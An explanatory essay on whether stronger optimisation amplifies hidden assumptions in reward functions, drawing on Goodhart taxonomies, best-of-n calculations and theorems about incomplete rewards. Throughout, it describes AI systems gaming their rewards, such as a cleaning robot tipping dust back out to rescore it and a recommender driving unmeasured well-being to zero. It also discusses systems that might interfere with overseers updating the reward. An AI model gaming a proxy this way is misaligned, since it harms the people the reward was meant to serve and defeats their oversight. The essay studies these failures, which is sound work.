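# Does stronger optimisation amplify the hidden assumptions in a reward function?

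## What a reward function leaves unsaid, and what stronger optimisation means

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, and engineers train or instruct an AI system to make that number as high as possible. Reward functions are the basis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from the rewards its actions earn, and they also guide the later stages of training for large language models. The number matches what the engineers want only under certain conditions, most of which nobody writes down.

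Many researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, believe that the harder a system optimises, the more likely it is to break those conditions, so that a small error in the reward grows into a large failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of artificial agents, says that optimisation "amplifies slight differences between what we say we want and what we really want". Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the same claim about current language models in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They argue that as capabilities grow, a shortcut that looks harmless in a controlled test can become a massive failure on complex real-world tasks.

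### The dust-collecting robot

Suppose a designer wants a clean flat and builds a robot whose reward is the weight of dust it collects in an eight-hour shift. The floor holds 100 grams, and the robot needs an hour to gather it. The designer expects the robot to clean for an hour and rest for seven, scoring 100. But a robot that tips its bin back onto the floor each hour and starts again will score close to 800, and the floor will be dirty for most of the shift. Russell and Norvig (1995) warned of a similar trick in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, in which the agent brings in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleans it up. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in a later edition describes the tipping version and advises rewarding the clean floor rather than the act of cleaning.

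The designer also assumed that the robot would not smash a vase to reach the dust behind it, jam the scale in its bin, scratch the furniture or run into people. Nobody tells a human cleaner these things. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, describes them as implicit safety constraints on the goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that a reward covering only one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about all the others, so an optimiser may cause major disruption there for a tiny gain on the task. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the list of other things the robot could break in the flat has no obvious end.

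The *true objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the robot, it is a clean and undamaged flat. The *proxy reward* is the reward the system gets in place of the true objective, in this case grams of dust. A *hidden assumption* is a condition that must hold for high proxy reward to mean a good outcome, but that the reward does not enforce, such as "the robot never puts dust back". A system's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. *Reward hacking* means getting high proxy reward in a way that fails the true objective, as the tipping policy does.

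*Reward misspecification* is any mismatch between the proxy reward and the true objective that changes which outcomes rank higher. Ranking matters because a reward can omit a good deal without harm. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it ties some outcomes that the owner values differently, but it never reverses the owner's ranking. If it rewards only the attic, it ranks a clean attic (1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (0), which the owner values twice as highly as the attic. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable if the two can rank outcomes in opposite orders like this.

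Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, distinguish three sources of misspecification: misweighting, ontological errors and errors of scope. A misweighted reward for the robot would count both dust and noise but penalise noise too little. An ontological error substitutes one concept for another, such as grams collected for cleanliness. A reward that measured cleanliness properly, but only in the living room, would have the wrong scope, because the robot could increase its reward by sweeping dust into the hall.

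### Measures of optimisation power

*Optimisation power* is how far a search or training process can push the proxy reward above what an unoptimised choice would score. Researchers usually report something easier to control, such as the number of candidates compared, the number of training steps, the size of the model or the number of search steps. The number of search steps can change what the dust robot does even when the reward function and its omission stay the same. Tipping out the bin earns no reward by itself, so a planner that looks one action ahead won't favour it, but a planner that looks two actions ahead will include the reward for collecting the dust afterwards.

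Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the effective search space of policies available to the agent. They vary it through model size, training steps, how fine-grained the agent's actions are and the quality of its observations. A better camera therefore counts as more optimisation power, which is reasonable, but the definition mixes two things that will need separating.

For language models, the strength of optimisation is usually measured by *KL divergence*, which describes how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the model gives output y before optimisation, and p(y) the probability afterwards. The divergence is the average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over outputs drawn from the optimised model. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, as here.

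One method of optimisation allows an exact calculation under a simple assumption. In *best-of-n* sampling, the system draws n candidate outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Rank all possible outputs by proxy reward and let u, between 0 and 1, be an output's percentile. If ties never occur, a single random draw has a uniform u, with density 1. The best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1 as n grows. The divergence between the two is the integral of nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) from 0 to 1. The ln n comes out whole, the remaining term is (n − 1) times the average of ln u, and that average is −1/n. Hence

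KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Ten candidates give 1.4 nats and 1,000 give about 5.9. At 5.9 nats, the selected outputs are, in geometric average, about 370 times likelier than they were before selection. Since the formula grows with the logarithm of n, each tenfold increase in candidates adds only about 2.3 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used up to 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats.

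*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula gives an upper bound on the true divergence rather than its exact value. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, best-of-n sampling doesn't change its output, so the true divergence is zero while the formula's value keeps rising with n.

KL is also a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increases KL far more than best-of-n does for the same gain in reward. A policy can drift far in directions unrelated to the reward, which raises KL, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and barely raise it. KL is therefore useful for comparing runs of one method, but the same value, say 10 nats, can reflect different amounts of optimisation in different methods. Gao and colleagues suggest using the proxy score instead,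 since optimisation directly increases it, and the two methods looked more alike on that scale.

### Two senses of "stronger"

When people say that a stronger optimiser will break a reward function, "stronger" may mean that it searches harder for reward, or that it understands the world and its designer better. The two often occur together, and much of the disagreement about the claim comes from conflating them.

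With a longer planning horizon and more practice runs, the dust robot searches harder and is more likely to find the tipping routine, and nothing about the change makes it less likely to use it. With a better model of the household instead, it can recognise a vase and predict that it could break and that the owner would be furious about the tipping. A robot that scores its plans only by grams of dust can predict the owner's anger perfectly and still give it no weight, and it can use its better understanding of bins and gravity to find better tricks. A robot whose choices depend on its estimate of what the owner wants would use the same knowledge to fill in what the reward left out. The effect of better knowledge therefore depends on which kind of robot training produces, and we can't determine that from optimisation power alone.

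The two senses are hardest to tell apart when model size increases, because a larger network can represent more policies, which widens the search, and also more about people and their purposes. Pan and colleagues count size as optimisation power. Wang and colleagues offer their hypothesis as an explanation of why reward hacking gets worse "as models get smarter", but in that hypothesis the amplification comes from the search pressure that training applies. How smart a model is and how much search pressure it is trained under are different variables, and an experiment can change one without the other.

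Gao and colleagues did something close to this. They optimised language models against a *reward model*, a neural network trained on human judgements to predict which outputs people prefer, whose predictions serve as the proxy reward. To save on human labels, they used a larger reward model in place of the human judges. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better true scores and gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true score was nearly the same. They take this to mean that the larger policy did not apply more optimisation power to the reward model. They compared only two sizes, and the models were far weaker than today's, but the result suggests that a bigger model does not necessarily optimise harder.

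### Goodhart's law and its variants

*Goodhart's law* is the general observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that observed statistical regularities "tend to collapse" under pressure from people who use them for control. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a designer who notices that robots which clean well use a lot of bleach, and so rewards the use of bleach. The robot then earns its reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

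*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal but can act only on a metric, and who keeps only the states of the world where the metric passes a threshold. Raising the threshold applies more optimisation pressure.

- **Regressional:** the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency*, gets tall players who are less good than their height suggests.
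- **Extremal:** selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may track storm damage well until the wind exceeds the speed for which its makers designed it, and read too low from there on.
- **Causal:** the regulator's own intervention changes the relationship. Someone who builds many windmills where a model predicts strong wind may slow the wind enough to invalidate the model.
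- **Adversarial:** other agents with different goals exploit the metric. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

The boundaries between these categories are not firm. Dust-tipping resembles cobra-breeding if the robot counts as an agent responding to an incentive, but it is causal if the robot is only the designer's tool, because it raises the metric without affecting the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this in their example of a teacher who alters grades, which is causal if the teacher is the regulator but belongs in another category if the teacher is an agent whom someone else regulates. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what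 the original law was about.

The objection about the regressional effect is partly right. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy is the true value plus independent noise, and the true value and noise are both normally distributed, the expected true value keeps rising as the proxy rises. The coach is disappointed, but would still do worse by picking short players. Gao and colleagues attribute the falls in true value in their experiments mainly to the extremal effect. They also include in this category proxies that ignore relevant features, as the dust reward ignores the vase.

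### Three strengths of the claim

"Stronger optimisation amplifies hidden assumptions" can therefore mean at least three things, and evidence for the mildest is not evidence for the most severe.

The *inflation claim* is that the option with the highest proxy score tends to be one whose score overstates its true value, and that the overstatement grows as a system compares more options. Scott Garrabrant makes a related argument in *Optimization Amplifies*, that strong search makes rare events likely and tiny differences in the target decisive. The inflation claim implies only that the chosen option will tend to be worse than its score suggests, so the true objective may still improve as optimisation gets stronger.

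The *reversal claim* is that, past some point, more optimisation lowers the true objective. Going past that point is called *overoptimisation*. If the claim holds, a designer would do better to stop before then, whereas under inflation alone the only reason to stop early would be to save the resources the search uses. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) similarly distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that the version that applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when this discrepancy has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. If they are right, the reversal claim is true of some proxies and false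 of others, and we can't tell which from the size of a typical error.

The *catastrophe claim* is that any omission from a reward function becomes catastrophic under enough optimisation. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) calls the limiting case an extinction-level Goodhart's law and asks which models would be informative for investigating it. The claim is false for some omissions. In the three-room house, a robot rewarded only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom can optimise perfectly, and the worst result is a dirty kitchen. A defender will answer that the house gives the robot nothing else to do, whereas an open world always offers some further way to raise the reward at the expense of whatever it omits. That assumption about the world needs its own argument. The claim is also hard to refute by observation, because a system with a record of good behaviour may not have optimised hard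 enough yet. A record of small failures cannot establish the claim either.

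## Why selecting the highest-scoring option magnifies small errors

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the options, but the one it selects can be very different from a typical one. Scott Garrabrant's 2018 post *Optimization Amplifies* is based on two toy models of this process. Neither model contains a reward function or anything that counts as an error, so applying them to misspecified rewards takes further argument.

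### Rare draws and near-ties

The first model uses random numbers from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which is the chance of a draw above 4 or below −4.) If p is the chance for one draw, the highest of n draws exceeds 4 with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 3% for 1,000 draws and 27% for 10,000. With a million draws, the chance that none exceeds 4 is about 2 in 100 trillion. As a rule of thumb, a rare event becomes likely once n reaches 1/p, which is about 32,000 here.

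Selecting the highest-scoring option makes rare events more common if they raise the score and rarer still if they lower it. A draw below −4 is as rare as one above 4, but the highest of ten draws falls below −4 only if all ten do, which will never happen in practice.

In the second model, the draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the winner is the one furthest from a target. With a target of 0.499, the top of the range is slightly further away than the bottom, so any draw above 0.998 beats everything on the low side. If no draw is that high, the remaining range is symmetrical about the target and either side is equally likely to win. The chance of a winner on the low side is therefore 0.5 × 0.998ⁿ, or 49% with 10 draws, 7% with 1,000 and about one in a billion with 10,000. A target of 0.501 favours the low side by the same amount. A designer who types 0.499 instead of 0.501 won't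 notice the error with 10 draws, but with 10,000 the winner will almost certainly be at the wrong end.

It's less clear that choosing the wrong end does much harm. Measured from 0.501, a winner near 1 is 0.499 away, while the best possible winner, at 0, is 0.501 away, a difference of only 0.002. In general, if the proxy reward and the true objective never differ by more than ε on any option, the option with the highest proxy reward is at most 2ε worse than the best one available, however hard the system searches. This is because the proxy can overrate the winner by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε. So Garrabrant's second model shows that strong selection makes the choice very sensitive to the target, but this sensitivity does no harm by itself. Harm requires a large error on some option the search can reach, even if the error is tiny on nearly all the others.

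### True value plus random error

Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. *The power of selection* (2022), a mathematical post on how far selection can move a result, justifies starting with normal distributions on the grounds that the sum of many small random influences is roughly normal. The scores have a standard deviation of √2. Since value and error have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score.

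The best of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. The best of 1,000 options by score therefore has an average score of 3.24 × √2, or 4.58, made up of 2.29 in true value and 2.29 in error. The same calculation for other numbers of options gives:

| Options compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Winner's error | True value with an error-free score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
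| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The overstatement grows with the number of options, but so does the true value, as Gao and colleagues showed for this case. The error makes up half of the score at every n. Small errors also stay small in this model. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, they would account for about 1% of the winning score, and the winner among 1,000 options would have an average error of 0.03.

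*Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers an extreme case in which three options are each worth exactly zero and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average, even though no other option was better.

Selection on a noisy score thus supports only the inflation claim, at least when the noise is normal and independent of the true value. Both conditions are open to doubt. The sum of many small influences is close to normal near the middle of the distribution, but selection picks from the far end, where the approximation is worst, and heavy-tailed errors can change the outcome. Independence can fail even in a very simple example.

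### A 2% option that wins

Joshua Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, imagines a language model that gives one of three answers to a prompt. The first two each come up 49% of the time, and users would find them acceptable with probability 0.9 and 0.6. The third comes up 2% of the time and is acceptable with probability 0.4. The reward gives 60% of its weight to true acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Their total rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the least acceptable answer gets the highest reward, by a margin of 0.02.

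A designer checking ordinary outputs would have little reason to suspect this reward. It ranks the two common answers correctly, and its correlation with acceptability across everything the model normally produces is about 0.88. Without optimisation, average acceptability is 0.743. Under best-of-n sampling, the third answer is selected whenever it is sampled, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. With four samples this probability is 8%, so selection mostly favours the first answer over the second, and average acceptability rises to 0.84. With 19 samples the average falls back below 0.743, and with 100 it is 0.47, approaching 0.4 as n grows further.

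The reversal claim is true in this example, even though neither the reward nor the set of answers has changed. Unlike in the value-plus-error model, better answers run out. Once the system reliably finds the first answer, further search can't improve on 0.9 and only turns up the third answer more often.

The third answer wins only narrowly. If true acceptability had 62% of the weight, the first answer would score 0.634 and the third 0.628, and heavy optimisation would push acceptability towards 0.9. As in Garrabrant's second model, a slight change of target moves the winner from one end to the other, but here true acceptability is 0.9 at one end and 0.4 at the other.

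Gans studies *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model to score highly on a reward model while penalising it for drifting from its original behaviour. The penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by a coefficient λ, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. At the optimum, the probability of each output is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ), where r is its reward. Gans writes the reward as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true acceptability and s is the spurious feature. The effect of training on outputs of a given quality then splits into two factors. The first, exp(αq/λ), favours good outputs. The second is the average of exp((1 − α)s/λ) among outputs of that quality.

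If the spurious feature has the same distribution at every level of quality, the second factor is the same at every level and cancels out. Stronger optimisation then raises acceptability even if the spurious feature has most of the weight, provided that the average is finite, which heavy-tailed errors can prevent. A spurious feature in the reward is therefore not enough on its own to cause a reversal. The reversal in the three-answer example happens because the spurious feature is strongest in the worst answer. Gans adds that the link between quality and the spurious feature may differ between the reward model's training data and actual use, so a designer who checked for a link in the training data could still miss one that arises in use.

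His numbers show that a reward can look good on ordinary outputs and fail under selection. He chose them to make that point, so they aren't evidence of how often real rewards fail this way.

### From errors to assumptions

The designer of that reward relied on the hidden assumption that no answer would score highly mainly because of the spurious feature. This was true of 98% of the model's outputs. An assumption that holds for nearly every option will probably hold for one picked at random, but it can still be false of the highest-scoring one.

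Suppose that one in 10,000 of the routines the dust-collecting robot might follow involves tipping dust back onto the floor. A designer who watches 100 routines picked at random has a 99% chance of seeing no tipping, and might reasonably conclude that the robot doesn't do it. A search through 100,000 routines has a 99.995% chance of including at least one tipping routine. Tipping scores far more than ordinary cleaning, so the search will choose a tipping routine if it finds one. The designer's test was a sound test of typical routines, but the robot will follow the highest-scoring routine the search finds, which is unlikely to be typical.

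Selection breaks an assumption in this way only if the search can reach options that violate it and violating it raises the score. The designer also assumes that the robot won't hum loudly at night, but a humming routine collects no more dust than a silent one, so selection leaves humming about as rare as it was. The assumptions most at risk are those the system can break to get a higher score, and a designer could try to find them by asking how breaking each assumption would affect the score.

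Trained neural networks seem to have many such exceptions. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the mistakes of image classifiers and similar networks, describes a network that had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. The network was almost always right but still misclassified some points, although a person who looked at the distances from the centre would soon have spotted the rule. In many dimensions, a network can learn to classify almost every example correctly and still get the exact boundary wrong. An adversary can then search for the exceptions with the same kind of gradient-based method that trained the network. A reward model is also a trained network, and a system that optimises its score runs a similar search, even if nobody intends an attack.

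### How much precision is enough

Garrabrant concludes that strong optimisation requires more exact knowledge. He says, roughly, that a scientist is good at telling a 0.01% probability from a 99.99% one, while a mathematician is good at telling 99.99% from 100%. The scientist's skill is enough for most purposes, but Garrabrant argues that under strong optimisation even an approximately correct result requires the mathematician's precision, because the search will find whatever lies in the last 0.01%.

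His argument applies even without an adversary, because any optimisation distorts small probabilities. He still thinks scientists are needed and that there is much to learn from experiments. He wants a deep formal understanding of how AI systems work, like the understanding engineers have of steam engines and rockets, but he isn't asking for certainty that a system will be safe, which he calls an impossibly high standard.

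One commenter objected to the rocket analogy. Rocket engineers know which effects they can ignore, such as gravitational waves and the pressure of light. Physicists have this kind of knowledge, but a mathematician cannot dismiss a strange counterexample just because it never comes up. I think this is a fair objection to the analogy, but it leaves open whether AI designers know which effects they can ignore.

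The opening of the post drew a sharper complaint. Garrabrant begins with the puzzle of finding the smallest number, evidently excluding 1, whose digits are all 0s and 1s in every base from 2 up to some limit. For bases 2 to 5 the answer is 82,000. For bases 2 to 6 nobody has found such a number or proved that none exists. A rough calculation suggests there is none, because the expected count of candidates that pass even the base-5 test falls by more than a quarter with each extra base-6 digit. A search up to 2,000 digits has also found nothing. Garrabrant agrees that anyone who just wants the right answer should trust the calculation. He would even bet the world on it rather than accept a 1% chance of destruction.

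A later reviewer thought this supported the opposite of his thesis, because a superintelligence can't change whether the number exists, and some bets in AI alignment might be just as safe without a proof. The reviewer has a point. Selection makes an exception nearly certain only if exceptions stay common enough as the search widens. In the puzzle, longer numbers provide more candidates, but the chance that each one works shrinks faster than the number of candidates grows, so even an unlimited search will probably find nothing. A hidden assumption could be safe for the same reason, but the designer would need reason to think that violations also become rare fast enough, and a low failure rate on ordinary options doesn't show that.

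### The comparison with computer security

Computer security deals with systems that must withstand a determined search for flaws. A program may contain a dozen bugs that are harmless enough in ordinary use but become serious when an attacker finds them and chains them together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, has argued that AI designers need the same *security mindset*, the habit of assuming that a search will find any flaw.

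Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, accepted Garrabrant's argument for AI vastly smarter than people, but doubted that it applied in less extreme cases. He pointed out that people often optimise against one another and keep each other in check fairly well without any deep understanding of how humans work. He suggested that the same balance might carry over, step by step, as AI systems grow more powerful, though he described himself as confused on the point.

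The reply was that defending software against human attackers already requires the same approach as defending it against superhuman ones would, and that the main difference is that failure usually does much less harm when the attackers are human. Shah agreed, but he still suspected that the systems people deploy won't look like a single agent optimising for particular preferences. The reply weakens his example, because a society can survive many burglaries and data breaches, but it doesn't show that mutual checks would fail while no party is much stronger than the rest.

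A second exchange began with Shah's view that people build useful things by understanding how the parts work and combining them deliberately, so better understanding of AI leads to systems that do what their designers want. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* replies that understanding is not enough when something much more powerful is searching for flaws, and that AI research may itself create that searcher. The post compares the designers to prison staff who put prisoners to work around the building. If the staff start watching one office block, the work there improves, but prisoners planning a tunnel can dig it from the next block. Similarly, a tool that reveals part of an AI system's reasoning may make the system more useful without making it secure.

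The post also disagrees with Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, who had said that only rather incompetent designers would lack a way to add new terms to an objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. Such patches work if someone notices the problem in time, but they work much less well if a powerful adversary is already inside the system by the time anyone notices.

Shah answered that designers should try to avoid creating such an adversary. He listed several ways the need for security might never arise. Powerful AI systems might not have explicit goals. People's own abilities might grow alongside those of their AI systems, so that no optimiser was ever far ahead of them. Researchers might solve the problem for a small increase in intelligence and use the resulting systems to design the next ones safely. If the problem proved too hard, people could agree not to build such systems.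 A series of quick fixes might also be enough, though he didn't like that argument. He thought some security-like thinking would still be necessary and failure rates would have to be very low, because a random failure could turn into adversarial optimisation and become hard to correct. All of this assumed gradual progress, and he said he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump.

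Avoiding an adversary deals with only part of Garrabrant's argument, because in his models nothing opposes the designer and the extreme results come from sorting alone. The third answer in Gans's example involves no deception either. Shah also hoped that systems would go wrong in small ways first, which would show designers the paths they had failed to imagine. Whether that happens depends on how steeply the damage rises with optimisation. In Gans's example, average acceptability falls from 0.84 at four samples to 0.81 at ten, so a designer who increased the number of samples slowly and kept measuring true acceptability would get some warning, which a designer who went straight from four samples to 100 would miss.

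The disagreement continued in the discussion of *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, where one participant says that current systems are safe only because they are weak, and that the security mindset will become necessary as they gain power. The opposing view is that the mindset fails for deeper reasons, and that greater capability may make it look worse. Garrabrant's arithmetic doesn't show which view is right, because it models a harder search and not a better understanding of what the designer wants.

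## Theorems on rewards that leave things out

The catastrophe claim assumes that a system can always raise its reward at the expense of something the reward omits. This isn't true in the three-room house, where cleaning one room takes nothing away from another. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a world where this trade-off is always possible and work out when an omission does unlimited harm.

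### Attributes that share one resource

In the model, a designer values L attributes of the world and wants more of each. The attributes compete for a shared resource, which is represented by a cost function C that rises with every attribute. Only states with C at or below zero are possible, and each attribute also has a lower bound. The designer gives the system a proxy reward that rises with J of the attributes and ignores the rest. The system then gradually moves the world towards the highest proxy reward it can reach. The results hold for any optimisation algorithm that eventually reaches that maximum.

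By Theorem 1, if the world settles in some state, every attribute that the reward omits is at its lower bound there. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its lower bound. The system could lower it slightly and spend the shared resource this frees on an attribute that earns reward. The proxy reward would rise, so the world had not yet settled.

Their example is a recommender system, which chooses the posts that people see online. The designer values four attributes equally: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, that the feed starts out diverse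 and healthy, and that the system raises the two rewarded attributes equally. It then passes through these states:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Highest true value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to starting value | 6.8 | 6.8 | 2 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Highest proxy reward | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

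The reversal claim holds here, and most of the loss in true value comes very late. The designer is better off than at the start until the proxy reward reaches 13.6. True value falls by 3.4 points as the proxy reward rises by its last 0.6 points.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point using each attribute's *sensitivity*, the value gained by raising it slightly divided by the resource this uses. In the example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.25 for revenue and only 0.07 for well-being, so moving resources from well-being to revenue raises total value. The sensitivities are equal when both attributes reach 5, and every further transfer loses more value than it gains.

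Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum need not be bad. If the attributes x and y can sum to at most 5 and the designer values x + 2y, a system rewarded only for y will push x to its minimum, which is also best for the designer. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which such trades must eventually become harmful. For every level of value u, the possible states worth at least u must form a *compact* set (ignoring the lower bounds), which roughly means that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than u. If this holds, then for any reward that omits an attribute and any level u, the true value will end up at or below u if the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough. If it fails, there is some incomplete reward under which the true value can keep returning above some fixed level, however far the lower bounds drop. Compactness holds, for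 instance, when value and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, sensitivities fall towards zero as attributes grow, and raising an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource.

### How low things can go

The proviso about lower bounds is important. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, considers a designer who values happiness x and beauty y equally but rewards only happiness, in a world where 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. If neither attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0. A designer who started with 3 of each is worse off, since the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but one who started with 2 of each is better off, since the total rises from 4 to 4.25.

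If beauty can fall as far as −10, the system will push it all the way down, because this raises happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total falls to −5.7. A lower bound would make the loss greater, but happiness could never exceed 4.33. The theorem therefore establishes that omitting an attribute would be disastrous if that attribute could fall far enough. Neth objects that this doesn't show that proxy optimisation actually lowers true value, because the bounds may not be that low. A recommender can reduce diversity to the same post repeated for ever, but no further. A system that could affect food supplies or the climate could do much more harm. How far an attribute can fall is a fact about the world that the model takes as given.

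Compactness also rules out any true objective with a worst possible value. If no state can be worth less than m, the set of states worth at least m includes every possible state, and that set is unbounded because attributes can fall without limit. Neth considers this requirement implausibly strong. Rescaling the happiness-and-beauty total to run from 0 to 1 preserves the ranking of outcomes, so the system does the same thing and the designer regrets it just as much, but Theorem 2 no longer applies.

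A weaker conclusion holds despite both objections. If every truly best state keeps some omitted attribute above its minimum, then a system that drives all the omitted attributes to their minimums can't end in a best state. The final state will be worse for the designer than the best available one, but it may still be better than the starting state.

Neth also criticises the model for covering only "subset proxies", rewards that leave out some attribute. A designer might know everything that matters but not how much, and so add up the attributes without weights. Or the designer might reward something that has no value in itself but usually accompanies something valuable, like the bleach in the cleaning example. Neither reward is a subset of the true objective, nor is Gans's, which adds a spurious feature.

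### Updating the reward as the system acts

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The simpler one is to forbid the system from changing any omitted attribute, so that every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true value. But in the recommender example, diversity and well-being take up 92 of the 100 units at the start, and revenue and engagement already split the remaining 8 in the best way, so a system that must leave diversity and well-being unchanged can do neither harm nor good. The restriction is also difficult to enforce when the omitted attributes are numerous and nobody has listed them.

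Their second remedy lets the designer watch the world and, at regular intervals, replace the reward or switch the system off. This isn't enough on its own, because a system might destroy a huge amount of some omitted attribute for a negligible gain in reward before the first interval ends. In the worst case, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the rewarded ones. Under this assumption, a designer who always rewards the J most sensitive attributes is guaranteed an improvement from each small enough step. The recommender's designer would reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, then stop. If the system can also leave omitted attributes unchanged, the designer can reward the most and least sensitive attributes together, update the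 choice repeatedly, and reach the best possible state.

The remedy works only if the system changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and doesn't interfere with their ability to update the reward. The designer must also know which attributes are currently the most sensitive. But the recommender's designer left out community well-being because it was so hard to measure, and would need to measure it to know when to stop. The model limits how much a reward can contain but not what the designer knows. This assumption is realistic when people can recognise a bad result but can't describe it in advance, and much less realistic when they can't see the result at all.

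### One wrong value among many

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, drop the assumption that the reward leaves something out. In their model, designers train an agent and check that its values are close to human values before deploying it. They ask how close those values need to be.

Let f(x) be the value people place on a state x of the world, and g(x) the value the agent places on it. An *optimiser* takes a starting probability for each state, the function g and a power k, and returns new probabilities. When k is zero, the probabilities stay the same. Raising k never lowers the average of g, and as k grows without limit, all the probability moves to states where g is at or very near its highest possible value. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's starting probability by exp(k·g(x)) and rescales the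 results to sum to 1. This is the formula for Gans's optimally trained language model, with k in place of 1/λ.

Cross and colleagues call g *catastrophic* if the average of f falls to its lowest possible value as k grows, for any optimiser and any starting probabilities. They call g η-catastrophic if the average ends up at or below some level η.

In the first framework, the world has N possible states and all values lie between 0 and 1. The designers accept an agent if its values, g, differ from human values, f, on at most a share β of the states. Theorem 4.1 applies when people value some states more than others and consider no state perfect, so that f is always below 1. A catastrophic agent can then pass the test if and only if β is at least 1/N. One such agent shares the human values exactly, except that it assigns the worst state a value of 1. Its values differ from human values on only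 one state, but that is the state it most prefers. Setting β below 1/N would exclude this agent, but also every other agent whose values weren't a perfect copy.

Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. People want both trains to go straight. If one turns, it loses time, and if both turn, they crash. The agent's reward function matches people's preferences on everything except the crash. The last three columns show the probabilities under a Boltzmann optimiser that starts with all four switch settings equally likely.

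| Setting | Human value | Agent's value | k = 0 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 25.9% | 0.7% |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% | under 0.1% |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Both turn | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70.4% | 99.3% |

The average human value falls from 0.5 to 0.26 and then to about 0.01. But with only four settings, one error is a quarter of the total, and the designers would notice that the agent's values correlate slightly negatively with their own.

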